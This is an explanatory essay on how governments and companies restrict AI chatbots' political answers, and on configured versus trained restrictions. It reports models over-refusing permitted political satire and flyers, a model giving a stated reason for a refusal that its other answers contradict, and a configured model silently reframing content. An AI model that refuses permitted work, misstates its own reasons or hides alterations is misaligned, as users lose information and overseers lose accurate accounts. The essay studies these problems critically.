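In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, proposed a policy that would reach much further. The agency argues that AI companies have led people to expect accurate answers that serve the user's purpose. A company that secretly trains a model to pursue an ideological aim could therefore be deceiving its customers, which federal law already forbids. Errors caused by the limits of the technology would not count as deception.

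As Arnold & Porter explain, a company could avoid liability by telling users about the aim. The notice would have to be prominent and lasting enough to change what they expect, and a sentence buried in the terms of service might not do.

This demand differs from China's because the FTC has no list of forbidden opinions and would let a company steer its model openly. But the FTC would still have to decide which answers are accurate and which are ideological, and its own examples are contentious. Rozen and Godoy (2026), in *US FTC says AI bias safeguards may run afoul of consumer law*, report that, according to the FTC, training a chatbot to avoid discriminatory answers could break the law. The digital rights group EFF (2026) argues that the policy would unconstitutionally restrict particular viewpoints, and that its disclaimers would compel companies to speak. Arnold & Porter thinks the FTC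 would probably answer that it is targeting misleading commercial claims, which the First Amendment does not protect.

There are few real cases to judge by so far. All but one of the FTC's examples are hypothetical, according to BCLP's *CTRL + ALT + DECEIVE* (2026), and the real case concerned exaggerated claims about what an AI product could do. The Federal Register's entry for the FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) still showed no effective date at the end of August. Even a final version would only explain how the agency interprets an existing law.

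State and federal demands can conflict in the United States. Colorado's original AI law required companies to avoid outputs that disadvantaged some groups, and the FTC believes the revised version could still make developers liable when their customers discriminate. The law appears to coerce companies into changing their models' output to advance the state's ideological objectives, according to the FTC (2026). Under the FTC's proposal, obeying a state law would not excuse an undisclosed distortion, and federal law might override the state's. No court has tested that theory, and in the meantime a Colorado developer could face state pressure to change an answer and federal pressure not to.

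In the United Arab Emirates, the law sets the limits on the global ChatGPT. The government reportedly wanted its own version to follow a political line, but that would be a buyer's preference, which need not appear in any law or published contract.

| Demand | Form | Force |
|---|---|---|
| China's 2023 measures | Binding law | A company that breaks them risks fines or closure |
| China's technical standard | Recommended standard | Advisory, but tied to the filing process |
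| Colorado's AI law | Binding state law | In dispute with the federal government |
| FTC proposal | Proposed reading of an existing federal law | No effective date at the end of August 2026 |
| Executive Order 14319 | Procurement condition | Binds federal agencies; suppliers can decline the sale |
| Reported Emirati wish for a political line | Informal pressure | Depends on the customer's bargaining power |

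Informal pressure is the hardest kind to trace, and a formal proposal can create it before taking effect. Arnold & Porter warns that any perceived bias in an AI system could prompt an FTC inquiry, and that this risk extends to customers who tune and deploy someone else's model. A cautious company might change its product's answers now, so the public would see the effects of a rule that no legislature had passed or court had reviewed.

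### How far the argument from national law goes

The argument supports a duty to obey a country's law within its territory. A company that wants to sell a chatbot in Germany can follow German law or stay out, as a foreign broadcaster can. The comparison isn't perfect, because a broadcaster sends one programme to everyone, while a chatbot answers one person in private and often helps that person write. A chatbot that won't draft a petition interferes with the user's own speech. Supporters can reply that private answers influence the public when millions of people get them. A mistaken restriction repeated across millions of answers also influences the public, which is a reason to apply speech rules more carefully to chatbots than to a single programme.

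It is much harder to justify a hidden restriction on the basis of this duty. If a court orders a newspaper to withdraw an article, the publisher knows about the order and can appeal, and readers can usually find out. But a user whose chatbot silently leaves out a fact has nothing to appeal against. China's standard requires services to publish their limitations and a summary of the models they use, but it does not require answers to include a notice when a restriction has changed them.

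A government could object that such notices defeat the purpose of the law. If a chatbot says it has omitted information about a march, users learn that something happened there. This is a serious practical objection, but it relies on the value of keeping people ignorant rather than on the authority of national law, so a government that makes it needs to defend that secrecy separately. The FTC's proposal, though vague, shows that a state can claim authority over chatbots' political answers and still demand disclosure.

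Restrictions that reach users abroad have even less support, since the argument rests on each country's right to govern speech at home. The 2023 measures formally stay within this limit by exempting services that don't serve the Chinese public. But the technical standard makes the limit hard to keep in practice, because its tests cover the model's unfiltered output in every supported language. A developer that passes the tests and then publishes the same weights worldwide also exports the restrictions trained into them. The measures don't require this, and the developer could tune a separate version for foreign users, but it would have to pay for the extra work.

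Calvert (2026), in *Chilling Political Dissent*, gives an example from the Oversight Board's study. People in Brisbane who want to protest against events in China or Saudi Arabia may get less help from models with their flyers, although Australian law allows the protest. The models in the study refused an average of 45% of requests made from Australia for material critical of China. The Board could not determine the cause, so this does not show that Chinese law produced the refusals. If it did, China would be influencing political speech in Australia, which is what it objects to foreign companies doing in China.

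National rules can also conflict within a single model. Suppose an American company builds a homework app on a Chinese open model whose developer trained it to avoid discussing certain events so that it would pass China's filing tests. Arnold & Porter point out that a company tuning another developer's model could face enforcement even if it cannot control many of the model's features. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies wants the FTC to go further and treat hidden influence from adversarial states as a material omission. The behaviour that helped the model pass in China could then become a legal risk for the American company, which may not know the model behaves this way.

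## The human-rights case against hidden restrictions

When national rules conflict within one model, its developer needs a basis for choosing between them. Free-expression groups say that international law already provides one. Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a UN treaty, protects everyone's freedom to seek, receive and impart information "regardless of frontiers". A woman who asks a chatbot why police shot at marchers is seeking information, and she imparts it when she uses the chatbot to write a leaflet. The Oversight Board points out that the UN committee that interprets the treaty gives political speech especially strong protection. The committee considers laws that punish criticism of a government incompatible with the treaty.

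The treaty binds states rather than companies, and China has signed but not ratified it. The standard applies to companies through the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which are not binding law. Principle 23 says that a company facing conflicting requirements should look for ways to honour human rights, and the Board takes this to cover government demands on AI models.

The Board applies this duty to accidental restrictions as well as deliberate ones. In *An Export We Don't Want*, Suzor, the Board member who helped lead its research, accepts that inadequate checks by companies could explain many of the refusals it found, without deliberate censorship. But a protester whose request is refused still doesn't get her leaflet, whatever the cause.

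### The test for a lawful restriction

The treaty allows governments to limit expression, but they have to justify each limit. The Global Network Initiative, whose members include technology companies, human-rights groups, investors and academics, explains the usual test in its *Policy Brief on Government Interventions in AI*. The limit must be in a public law precise enough for people to know what it forbids (legality). It must serve an aim that Article 19 lists: protecting the rights or reputations of others, national security, public order, public health or morals. The government must also show a direct and immediate connection between the words and a specific threat (necessity), and choose the least intrusive measure that would work (proportionality).

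| Part of the test | A ban on insulting the monarch | A ban on inciting violence |
|---|---|---|
| Legality | Fails if "insult" could mean any criticism | Passes if the law defines incitement clearly |
| Legitimate aim | Arguably passes, since the list includes reputations | Passes, since it protects public order and other people's rights |
| Necessity | Fails, because mocking a king does not in itself endanger anyone | Passes when the words are likely to lead directly to an attack |
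| Proportionality | Fails if the penalty is prison and a public reply would do | Passes if it covers only speech that urges violence |

By this test, a chatbot should be free to write a flyer that calls a king extravagant, but should refuse to write one that tells marchers to burn down his palace tonight. Article 20 of the same treaty requires states to prohibit advocacy of national, racial or religious hatred that incites violence, and the Board has told Meta to remove posts that urge violence. The models in the Board's study were stricter than the test requires. They refused over 90% of requests for violent material about free and repressive countries alike, although many of those requests asked only for a satirical limerick.

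China's ban on content that harms the nation's image does badly on the first two parts of the test, legality and legitimate aim. The phrase is too vague for citizens to know what they may not write, and protecting a country's image is not on the list of legitimate aims. If the Emirati government's reported wish for a political line ever shaped a public chatbot, the resulting restriction would fail on legality alone, because a customer's private preference is not a law.

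In October 2025, the free-expression officials of the UN, the OSCE (a security organisation whose members include most European states) and two other regional organisations applied the same test to AI. Their *Joint Declaration on AI, Freedom of Expression and Media Freedom* says restrictions should not suppress legitimate political commentary or satire. It also says that a state may limit expression for a good reason, but that the right to form an opinion without manipulation is absolute.

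Hidden reframing is harder to notice than refusal, which gives critics another reason to consider it worse. But the officials do not say exactly when a slanted answer becomes manipulation, and newspapers have slanted the news for centuries. The best reply to the newspaper comparison is probably that readers usually know who publishes their newspaper.

### What the Board wants companies to do

In July 2026, the Board recommended that AI companies publish how they respond to government requests that affect a model's output. The disclosures would cover training, later tuning, pre-release review, and the period after release. The earlier stages matter because a government that gets what it wants during training has no need to request a block later. If a ministry persuades a developer to drop a newspaper critical of the government from the training data, the company will have no deleted answer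 to include in its statistics.

The Board also wants each company to publish a policy for demands that conflict with human-rights law. It doesn't prescribe what the policy should be, but a public one would let users and governments see when the company departs from it.

The Board says users should get a clear notice naming the restriction and the country whenever a restriction causes a refusal or influences an answer. This goes further than OpenAI's promise about legally required omissions, because it also covers restrictions that come from company policies or informal government pressure. The company has to supply the explanation, since the model's own explanation can be wrong. Claude Sonnet 4 declined to write a flyer against Türkiye's president. Its stated reason was that it would not target any political figure "regardless of country", but it wrote every flyer the Board requested against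 Donald Trump.

Companies can give notices of this kind in at least some cases. In 2024, after the Board recommended it, Meta began telling users when it had removed their posts because of a government request. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic responded in June 2026 to criticism of a hidden, non-political restriction on its Fable 5 model, which had been passing some requests about building advanced AI to an older model. The company agreed to show users each time this happened, and developers who reach the model through their own software would also get a reason for each refusal. Both companies knew which post or request they had acted on, but a company with a restriction in its model's weights would have to discover the restriction before it could notify users.

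The Board therefore asks companies to look for restrictions that their models have learned by accident. One way is to send the same request about many countries, as the Board did. In *AI chatbots at risk of fueling government restrictions on online speech* (Tang, 2026), Carlos Carrasco-Farré of Esade Business School suggests that such audits be run in several languages and that developers avoid counting thousands of copies of one state narrative as independent voices. Even if nobody can explain a pattern that an audit reveals, finding it is enough to warn people.

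Business and government customers need that warning too, and the Board wants it in the standard documentation that accompanies a model. The Guiding Principles make companies responsible for harm directly linked to them through their business relationships. A charity looking for a writing tool for its campaigns, for example, could use the warning to choose another model or test the tool first.

The Board cannot force any of this on the industry because its binding decisions cover only content on Meta's platforms. Engadget's *The Oversight Board says leading AI models might be restricting free expression* reports that no other company has publicly shown interest in working with it. Several AI companies did not immediately reply to the Associated Press about the study. Osmonbekov (2026) reported in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate* that in August,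 Meta declined to comment and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did not respond. This leaves users without an explanation from the companies best placed to give one, though it does not show that the findings are right.

### What companies disclose about government requests

AI companies already publish figures on government requests, but most of these figures concern users' data. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 620 "non-content" requests, 146 "content" requests and 28 emergency requests for the first half of 2026. In OpenAI's reports, "content" requests are for the text or files that a user put into the service or got out of it, not for changes to what ChatGPT says. Police might seek such material with a search warrant.

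The closest thing to a disclosure about answers comes from the EU's Digital Services Act. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* reports that the company received no orders under the act from EU member states that year, either to act against illegal content or to provide information. The figure covers ChatGPT and is useful, but it excludes governments outside the EU, private pressure and requests made during model training.

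Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) has a similar gap. It links to reports on government requests for data and gives figures for banned accounts, but has no category for demands to change the model's answers. The company's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) covers only some features of Claude.ai.

Google set a better precedent before chatbots. Its *Government requests to remove content* report gives counts for every six months. In *Government Requests to Remove Content from Google*, Maynard, who worked on the company's reports for a decade, describes a dataset that covers 42 products and records who made each request, the stated reason and what Google did. The reasons include national security and criticism of the government, so a reader can see how often officials used each one. It is unclear whether the 42 products include Gemini.

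AI companies could not simply copy Google's reporting format, which counts items such as web pages and videos. A demand to make a model more respectful of a president doesn't concern a specific item. A useful entry would have to describe the subject of the demand, the stage of development involved, the countries affected and the company's response. Until companies publish such entries, outsiders can't tell a company that has received no such demands from one that has quietly agreed to several.

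### Restrictions in democracies

Other free-expression groups focus less on repressive governments. The Future of Free Speech's *That Violates My Policies* compares laws in six jurisdictions and ranks the United States as the most protective of speech and China as the least. But it also criticises the European Union's broad hate-speech rules and South Korea's strict use of defamation law. On this view, a democracy's speech rules must meet the same standards of precision and necessity as a monarchy's, even though its citizens can vote to repeal them.

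The group also criticizes restrictions that no government requested. It finds that companies generally use vague terms in their rules on hate speech and disinformation, and that none of the eight developers it examined discloses its training datasets or its reinforcement learning, the part of post-training that uses rewards. A company could therefore publish every government request it receives without users knowing what limits it chose itself. The Board's proposed notices would help because they cover company policy, but only if the policy is specific enough to cite.

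### Complying or leaving

A company that refuses to obey unjust speech laws may have to leave some countries, and its users there would depend on models that their government controls or approves. This is the most serious problem for the human-rights view, because those users are the people it is most meant to protect.

The alternative to an American chatbot with a few local restrictions can be a Chinese model that is less frank. Alibaba's Qwen3 came last in The Future of Free Speech's tests and systematically refused its prompts on contentious subjects. In the Board's study, all 60 opinions that DeepSeek-V3 gave about China's leaders and institutions were favourable. A Thai student might reasonably prefer an American chatbot that won't mock the king, but answers everything else frankly, to one that also defends the army.

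Google faced a similar choice with its search engine. In 2006 it opened a censored Chinese site, where it told users when it had left out results. In 2010 it stopped censoring and redirected visitors to its Hong Kong site, and most people in mainland China kept using domestic search engines. Neither approach gave them uncensored search, though Google at least told users of the censored site when results were missing.

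Human-rights standards give companies options between full compliance with a restriction and leaving the country. The Global Network Initiative tells companies to comply with applicable law while respecting human rights as far as possible. In practice, a company should document each demand, read it narrowly, challenge it if it is disproportionate and notify users where the law allows. A company ordered to protect a king from insults could refuse to write limericks that the law clearly covers, but still explain the monarchy's budget. It could also apply the restriction only in that country, as social media companies do when they geo-block a post.

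The restrictions that critics have found also go well beyond what the fear of losing a market can justify. That fear might justify refusing to write a limerick for a user in Bangkok, but not for one in Brisbane. It doesn't justify hiding the reason for a refusal either, unless the government also forbids disclosing it.

Some governments will forbid companies from disclosing restrictions, which leaves companies with a hard choice. A company could perhaps defend unexplained refusals as necessary to stay in the country, since they still show users that something is missing. It would be much harder to defend a model that describes the killing of peaceful marchers as the restoration of order, because the company would then be deceiving the people whose access to information was its reason for staying.

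The comparison with state-aligned models is also a poor guide if a company makes it separately for each demand. The state's model will usually look worse, so the company could justify each new concession until the two models barely differed. The Global Network Initiative suggests that companies consider a human-rights impact assessment when they enter or leave certain countries. An assessment before entry would be a good time to decide which demands would make the company withdraw, while it still has few local customers and contracts to lose.

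Critics who agree on these points still disagree about restrictions that are fully disclosed. Some reject them outright because disclosure doesn't make a bad law acceptable. In their view, a ban on insulting a king fails the test whether or not the chatbot mentions it, since a user in Bangkok is still refused the limerick. They would want the company to write it or withdraw from the country. Others would tolerate a limit that a published law requires, as long as it applies only in that country and users can see when it affects an answer. The Global Network Initiative's advice is close to this position.

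The Board is somewhere between the two. It regards laws against criticising rulers as illegitimate, but it does not tell companies to defy them everywhere, and its proposed notices make little sense unless it expects some companies to comply. Its approach depends on companies knowing when a restriction has affected an answer and which country it came from, so where they put the restriction matters as much as their willingness to disclose it.

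## The case for setting restrictions by direct configuration

On the engineering view, a company should tune its model only for the language and put any restriction that a country's speech law requires in a separate setting. Staff and auditors can read that setting and test it by switching it on and off. The company can limit it to one country, tell users when it affects an answer, and delete it when the law changes. A restriction trained into the model's weights is much harder to undo, because the company has to train the model again and then check what else the training changed.

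Most of the technology needed for direct configuration already exists. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) rated 20 ways to monitor, verify or control a model while it runs, and found that 15 use technology already in production at a major provider. Ansari assumed in these ratings that whoever runs the model wants the controls to work, and judged none of the 20 adequate against a technically advanced state that runs the model itself. Direct configuration therefore suits a company that intends to follow its own rules, but offers much less protection when the government that wants the restriction also operates the chatbot.

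### How the tools work

The simplest tool is a system prompt that varies by country. The service looks up the user's country and places the paragraph stored for it ahead of the user's message. The model then responds to the combined text. If an engineer deletes the paragraph, the change takes effect in the next conversation, without any training.

But a system prompt only instructs the model, which may misread the instruction or apply it too broadly, and the software doesn't record whether the instruction changed a given answer. Users don't normally see the instruction either. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) promises openness when the company significantly changes a model's behaviour through system messages or because of local law. Without such a promise, an operator in Velmora, the invented country where police shot eleven marchers on a bridge, could quietly tell the model to call the marchers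 rioters.

A classifier, which sorts text into categories such as allowed and forbidden, can check what the model writes. Developers traditionally train one on thousands of labelled examples. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that such a classifier is not given the written policy and has to infer it from what the examples in each category have in common. Changing the policy means retraining the classifier. The gpt-oss-safeguard models, which anyone can download, take the policy as an input instead. The operator supplies a written rule and the text to check, and the safeguard model returns a verdict with its reasoning about how the rule applies. If Velmora amends its law, the operator can edit the rule without retraining the model.

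A model that rereads the written rule for every text is slow and takes a lot of computing. In some launches, OpenAI devoted as much as 16% of its total computing to safety reasoning, and it uses small, fast classifiers to pick out the texts that need a closer look. A classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can also be more accurate than a model that reads the rule. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* covers several languages only in ordinary chat, so a Gulf government can learn little from it about how well the model would apply a written rule to Emirati Arabic.

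*LPG* (Li, Zhao and Xiao, 2026) speeds up the check by compressing the reasoning into ten internal steps that never appear as text. Its classifier returns a short verdict that identifies the violated clause, and it ran about 11 times faster than a model of similar size that reasons in writing. An auditor can see which clause the classifier applied, but not the full reasoning behind the verdict.

The model drafts an answer, and the service holds the draft while a classifier compares it with the rules for the user's country. If the draft breaks a rule, an output filter cuts the offending passage or replaces the whole answer, adds the notice stored with that rule and logs the rule's number.

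Cutting a sentence can make the remaining ones misleading. *DynaGuard* (2025) offers an alternative in which the checking model explains the violation and the main model uses that explanation to revise its draft. The revised answer will probably read better, but readers won't be able to tell that something was left out unless the notice stays attached.

A location rule applies restrictions according to where the user is. X used one in January 2026 on Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, after people had used it to make sexualised images of women and children. *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok* (Kapoor, 2026) reports that X blocked Grok from generating images of real people in bikinis or underwear, but only in places where such images are illegal. A separate ban on editing photographs of real people in this way applied to all users. A category of image is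 easier to restrict than a political opinion, but the case shows that a company can add a location rule to a generative model at short notice.

Companies can also apply a configured restriction in the wrong places. Apple checks customers' engraving requests against lists of forbidden keywords, and in 2021 the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab found that it was applying Chinese political censorship in Taiwan and Hong Kong. Citizen Lab's *Engrave Condition* (2022) reports that in a follow-up test six months later, Apple had dropped this censorship in Taiwan but not in Hong Kong. But outsiders could find this error by trying different words, and Apple could correct it in one place without changing the rules elsewhere.

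### A specimen rule

Suppose a Velmoran court forbids anyone to publish the names of the police officers charged over the bridge shooting until their trial ends. Courts in democracies sometimes make similar orders to protect a trial. The chatbot's operator might write this rule:

| Part of the rule | Text |
|---|---|
| Scope | Answers in any language to users whom the service places in Velmora |
| Restriction | Leave out the names of the four officers charged over the May shooting |
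| Not restricted | The shooting, the number of deaths, the charges, the trial, and criticism of the police or the court |
| Legal basis | High Court of Velmora, Order 212 of 3 June 2026, paragraph 4 |
| Message to the user | "A court order in Velmora bars us from naming the officers charged over the May shooting. We have left their names out of this answer." |
| Expiry | The verdict or 3 June 2027, whichever comes first; any extension needs a new court order |

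The message says what type of information was left out and why, as OpenAI promises to do in ChatGPT. The line on what the rule doesn't restrict is just as important, because it gives testers something to check. From Velmora, they can ask who faces charges, how many people died and whether the police acted lawfully. Only the first answer should leave anything out. The same questions from Toronto should produce complete answers and no notice.

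A written restriction with an expiry date lapses if everyone forgets about it, whereas one trained into the model's weights stays until somebody removes it.

Putting a vague law in a configuration table doesn't make it clear. An operator could enter "Do not harm the dignity of the state", and a classifier would still label every answer as allowed or forbidden, but nobody could say beforehand which answers should pass. An operator that receives such a demand can ask the government to list what it forbids, and has a good reason to refuse the demand if the government won't.

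### Models that follow settings at run time

Ordinary post-training gives a model one set of limits, which a system prompt can't always change. In *Controllable Safety Alignment*, Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues (2024) gave an open Llama model instructions for a public prosecutor's office that allowed it to discuss bias in how criminals choose victims. When asked why the targets in a case were all male college students of colour, the model still declined to answer. An operator that wants looser limits in one country than in another could run into the same problem.

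The researchers therefore trained models to follow a "safety config", a written description of what a particular organisation allows. In their design, an expert at the organisation writes the config, and the model's provider reviews it, makes any necessary changes and puts it in the system prompt. Other users of the service can't alter the config.

To train the models, Zhang and colleagues listed eight categories of risk, such as violence and violations of privacy. A config can allow any subset of the eight, which gives 256 combinations, and each can be worded in ten ways, for 2,560 possible configs. The researchers paired requests with configs that allowed the content and configs that didn't. They then gave each candidate answer a small penalty for every allowed risk it contained, a larger one for failing to address the request, and the largest for every forbidden risk. Using about 122,000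 pairs of better and worse answers, they trained the models to help as far as the config allowed and to decline when helping would require breaking it.

The scoring method also deters blanket refusal. Each answer receives

*score = h × f*

where *h* is its helpfulness, from 0 to 1, and *f* is +1 if it obeys the config and −1 if it doesn't. A refusal scores zero, so a model that refuses everything earns nothing. On 200 prompts written by specialists, human raters judged 77% of the trained Llama model's answers helpful and within the config, and 8% helpful but in breach of it.

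One test config was for a book publisher in Arab and Islamic regions that doesn't allow alcoholic drinks in its books. When the researchers requested a story about someone who opens a bar, the trained model had its heroine serve juice, coffee and tea. This would suit the publisher, but the model made the substitution without refusing or leaving a visible gap, and if it handled the shooting in Velmora the same way, it would reframe the event. The model also wrote in the story that alcohol is prohibited across those regions, which is false for several Arab countries, so a setting about what fiction may contain had affected a statement of fact.

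Newer systems follow even unusual policies. *Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment* (2026) describes a model that scores answers against whatever policy the operator supplies, including one that forbids refusals. People therefore have to judge whether a policy is acceptable, so the provider's review is very important.

Rulebooks can be too long for a model to read at once. The policies in one test set often exceeded the scoring model's limit of 8,192 tokens (words and word fragments), so its developers used software to retrieve the 20 policies most relevant to each conversation. The search found nearly all the relevant policies, but any rule it misses has no effect on the answer, even though the company has published the rule and believes it is in force.

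### What platforms learned from withholding posts

Social media companies have more than a decade of experience with restrictions that apply in one country. Until 2012, Twitter (now X) could obey a country's order against a post only by removing it worldwide. In January 2012, the company announced that it could withhold a post in one country and leave it visible elsewhere (Twitter, 2012). It said it would act only on valid legal requests about specific content and would not screen posts in advance.

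When Twitter withheld a tweet in a country, users there saw a box that read "Tweet withheld". Twitter's *Country Withheld Content*, a help page, says that the company determined each user's country from the internet address and tried to email the author to say where the request came from, unless the law forbade it. The author could then challenge the request. Twitter also sent requests to a public archive, and X's *Removal Requests* (2022) says that the company typically restored posts after a successful appeal or when an order expired.

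This openness let outsiders study the system. *A Dataset of State-Censored Tweets* (2021) contains 583,437 posts that Twitter withheld between 2012 and 2020, drawn from a sample of about 1% of tweets. In *State & Geopolitical Censorship on Twitter (X)*, Çetinkaya and Elmas (2025) compared 197 withheld accounts with similar unrestricted accounts. After the withholding began, likes and retweets fell by about 25% and new followers per day fell by about 90%.

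They also examined 38 Russian state-affiliated accounts that Twitter withheld in the European Union in 2022. Most of those with European audiences gained followers more slowly afterwards, while some with audiences elsewhere kept growing. The overall change across the 38 accounts was not statistically significant, but the pattern fits what we would expect if a restriction's effects stay mostly within the region where it applies.

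A chatbot's operator can't copy this system directly, because a court can point to an existing post but not to an answer that a model hasn't written yet. X says it does not comply with requests that fail to identify content on its platform, and no demand about a chatbot's future answers could meet that condition. Liu and colleagues note that restrictions on a model apply to requests rather than items, so they multiply with every new prompt and phrasing. The operator has to describe a subject in advance and check every answer for it, a kind of filtering that Twitter called "neither desirable nor realistic" in 2012.

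The notices also reach fewer people than those on withheld posts, because only the person who asked the question sees the refusal. A blocked answer has no author who can appeal, as a withheld post does, and no original that people abroad can still read. Researchers could collect half a million withheld tweets because Twitter labelled each one. To give outsiders comparable data, a chatbot's operator would have to publish its rules and how often each one changed an answer.

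### Whether dialect tuning is evidence of censorship

The engineering view can also be used to defend companies that tune models for governments with strict speech laws. Such a company wouldn't need a dialect model to censor its chatbot, since a rule could block a chosen subject more exactly and in any language. Tuning a model for a dialect is therefore weak evidence that a company plans to censor.

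Suppose 90% of governments that want a censored chatbot would order dialect tuning, and 80% of other governments would too. An order then multiplies the odds that a government wants censorship by 0.9 ÷ 0.8, or 1.125, which raises a one-in-three probability to only 36%. These figures are invented, but the increase will be small whenever governments want the dialect for its own sake.

The argument for direct configuration fits part of the Emirati case, since the legal limits that OpenAI plans for the global ChatGPT do not require a dialect model. But Albergotti also reported a hope for a political line, which is separate evidence, and the ease of writing a rule does not weaken it.

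The argument also assumes that the customer wants to block particular subjects. A government that wants a favourable account of its history needs the model to write one, and a filter can only remove or replace what the model has written. A system prompt could instruct the model to write one, although OpenAI has ruled out using system prompts to compromise objectivity in ChatGPT. The prompt would also be a written instruction that an employee could leak or a court could demand, whereas a tuned model contains no such text. Tuning on a few hundred examples in a ministry's preferred tone might also affect subjects nobody had thought to list.

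Tuning also appeals to a government that wants its restrictions to apply in schools or offices that run their own copies of a model, where the original operator's filters don't apply. This matters less for ChatGPT, because OpenAI runs it on its own service. Trained restrictions also aren't necessarily permanent. Ansari notes that further tuning can remove controls inside a model, while those on the hosting platform can persist.

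Some companies can't rely on rules alone, because China's technical standard also covers a model's unfiltered answers. Apple's plans for China show that a company with an easy filter may still train a special model. In early 2025, Neowin's *Apple Intelligence in China to get a taste of censorship, says report* described a plan to put Alibaba's software on top of Apple's models as a "censorship layer", which Alibaba could change at the government's request. The Next Web's *Apple trained its own AI model for China* reported that by 2026 Apple had trained a separate model for China and added Alibaba's Qwen to the product. Apple may have had other reasons, such as better performance in Chinese or easier approval.

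The original plan also shows that direct configuration can be hidden from users. MacRumors' *Apple Intelligence Plan for China Detailed in New Report* (2025) said that Alibaba's layer would allow government-directed filtering "without the user knowing it". A filter makes an honest notice possible, but the company must still choose to show one.

Dialect tuning alone is therefore little reason for suspicion and no reason for reassurance. A company could resolve much of the doubt by asking its model the same political questions before and after tuning, in both the dialect and the standard language, and publishing all the answers.

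### Whether precise rules invite more censorship

An easy and precise way to restrict speech may encourage governments to demand more restrictions. EFF raised this worry when Twitter introduced country-level withholding in 2012. EFF accepted that the system would reduce censorship at first, because Twitter had previously removed posts for everyone, but repeated critics' warning that "if you build it, they will come". NNSquad's *Twitter's new "push-button" censorship regime*, a post on a mailing list for supporters of an open internet, expressed a similar fear.

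Government demands on Twitter grew between 2012 and 2021. In the first half of 2012, five governments asked Twitter to act against a total of 18 users, and it refused every request, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Twitter refused government requests to remove tweets* (2012). By 2014, Twitter was withholding a Ukrainian nationalist party's account in Russia and posts that Pakistan's telecoms regulator considered blasphemous or unethical. EFF pointed out that Twitter had no staff or assets in either country, and concluded that it had "caved". In the second half of 2021, Twitter received 47,572 legal demands covering 198,931 accounts.

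X also became more compliant. It removed or withheld at least some of the content in 51% of the 2021 demands, and that figure rose to nearly 71% in its next report, as The Washington Times (2024) noted. In India, X told a court that it had complied with 91.49% of the government's 29,118 removal requests in the first half of 2025, as Thyagarajan reported for the legal news site Bar and Bench. In March 2025, X withheld the account of Ekrem İmamoğlu, the mayor of Istanbul, after Türkiye's main opposition party named him its presidential candidate.

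These figures don't prove that the tool caused the demands. Twitter grew over the same period, and Japan made half of the 2021 demands, nearly all of them under laws on financial crime, drugs and prostitution. But being able to hide content in a single country could plausibly make a company more willing to comply. Hiding an opposition candidate's account in one country would harm the company much less than deleting it worldwide, which would cause an international scandal.

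The best reply is that governments will still demand restrictions if a company refuses to build the tool. A government may block the whole service or, with a chatbot, require changes to the weights, as China in effect already does. A convenient tool makes censorship more likely if the company would otherwise refuse the demand. But if the company would otherwise retrain the model, a precise rule spares users in other countries and leaves a record that people can challenge.

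A company can deliberately keep restrictions somewhat difficult to add. It could require a published legal order for every rule, reject demands on vague subjects, and let each rule expire so the government has to ask again. These safeguards work only while governments tolerate them. According to Meta's *Content Restrictions Based on Local Law*, a few countries now oblige the company to restrict content automatically and at scale. Meta usually tells users which authority requested a restriction, but it doesn't offer this notice in seven places, including Brazil, Hong Kong and India, mainly for legal and regulatory reasons.

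If a government banned chatbots from notifying users that an answer had been restricted, a directly configured restriction would still apply only in that country and be easy to withdraw. But a user who received an altered answer would have no more warning than if the restriction had been trained into the model's weights.

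## Whether political differences come from training data or deliberate restriction

A company can keep every deliberate restriction in a settings file and still sell a politically slanted model, because the slant may come from the training text. The company would then have no rule to publish and no court order to cite in a notice. What direct configuration can achieve therefore depends on how much of the difference between models' answers is deliberate.

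Political differences in models' answers have two main explanations. Models may repeat a government's account because they learned from text that the government wrote, influenced or censored. Or developers may have trained or filtered their models to avoid certain subjects, usually because a regulator expects it. If training data is the cause, the slant should depend on the language of the prompt and appear even in models from companies with no reason to please that government. If deliberate restriction is the cause, it should depend on who made the model and remain when the prompt is in English. One model can show both patterns, and refusals behave differently from slanted answers.

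### Scripted news in the training data

Chinese newspapers regularly print articles scripted by the Communist Party's Publicity Department or another central body. Waight and colleagues took 530,694 articles that earlier research had traced to such scripts and added 198,872 from an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political doctrine. They searched for the same wording in CulturaX, a public training dataset made from web pages, and counted two documents as a match if they shared enough five-word sequences. Research assistants read a sample of pairs just above the cut-off and thought that in at least 85.6% of them, one document had copied the other or both had copied a common source.

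About 3.1 million documents matched, which is 1.64% of the Chinese part of the dataset and roughly 41 times the number of pages from Chinese-language Wikipedia. The share rose to between 3% and 24% among pages that mentioned a given political leader or institution, but stayed near the overall rate for pages about football or the weather. Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site, so a developer who excluded official websites would still take in most of the scripted wording from sites that had copied it.

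Companies don't publish the training data of their commercial models, so the researchers looked for traces of it in the models' output. They chose 1,000 twenty-word phrases typical of state-coordinated text, gave each model the first ten words, and checked whether its completion closely matched the rest. GPT and Claude models produced close matches for between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases, at least as often as for common phrases from ordinary Chinese web pages. The models had very probably seen the text in training. But a model can complete a slogan and still criticise the party that wrote it, so this test is weak evidence of the models' political opinions.

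### What the scripted news does to a model

The researchers changed the training text and observed the result in only one of the paper's six studies. They gave extra pretraining in Chinese to three copies of Llama 2, a Meta model with 13 billion parameters and very little Chinese in its training data. One copy was trained on scripted news, another on unscripted news from state-controlled papers on similar topics and from the same years, and the third on ordinary web pages. All three copies then received the same English-language training in answering questions.

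The researchers used GPT-4o to compare the copies' answers to 144 questions about China with those of a model without the extra pretraining. After 6,400 scripted articles, the copy gave the more favourable answer almost 80% of the time, where 50% would mean no change. The researchers also collected about 7.2 million web articles that Xinhua, China's largest state news agency, published from 2012 to 2022, an average of 6,400 articles in less than four days.

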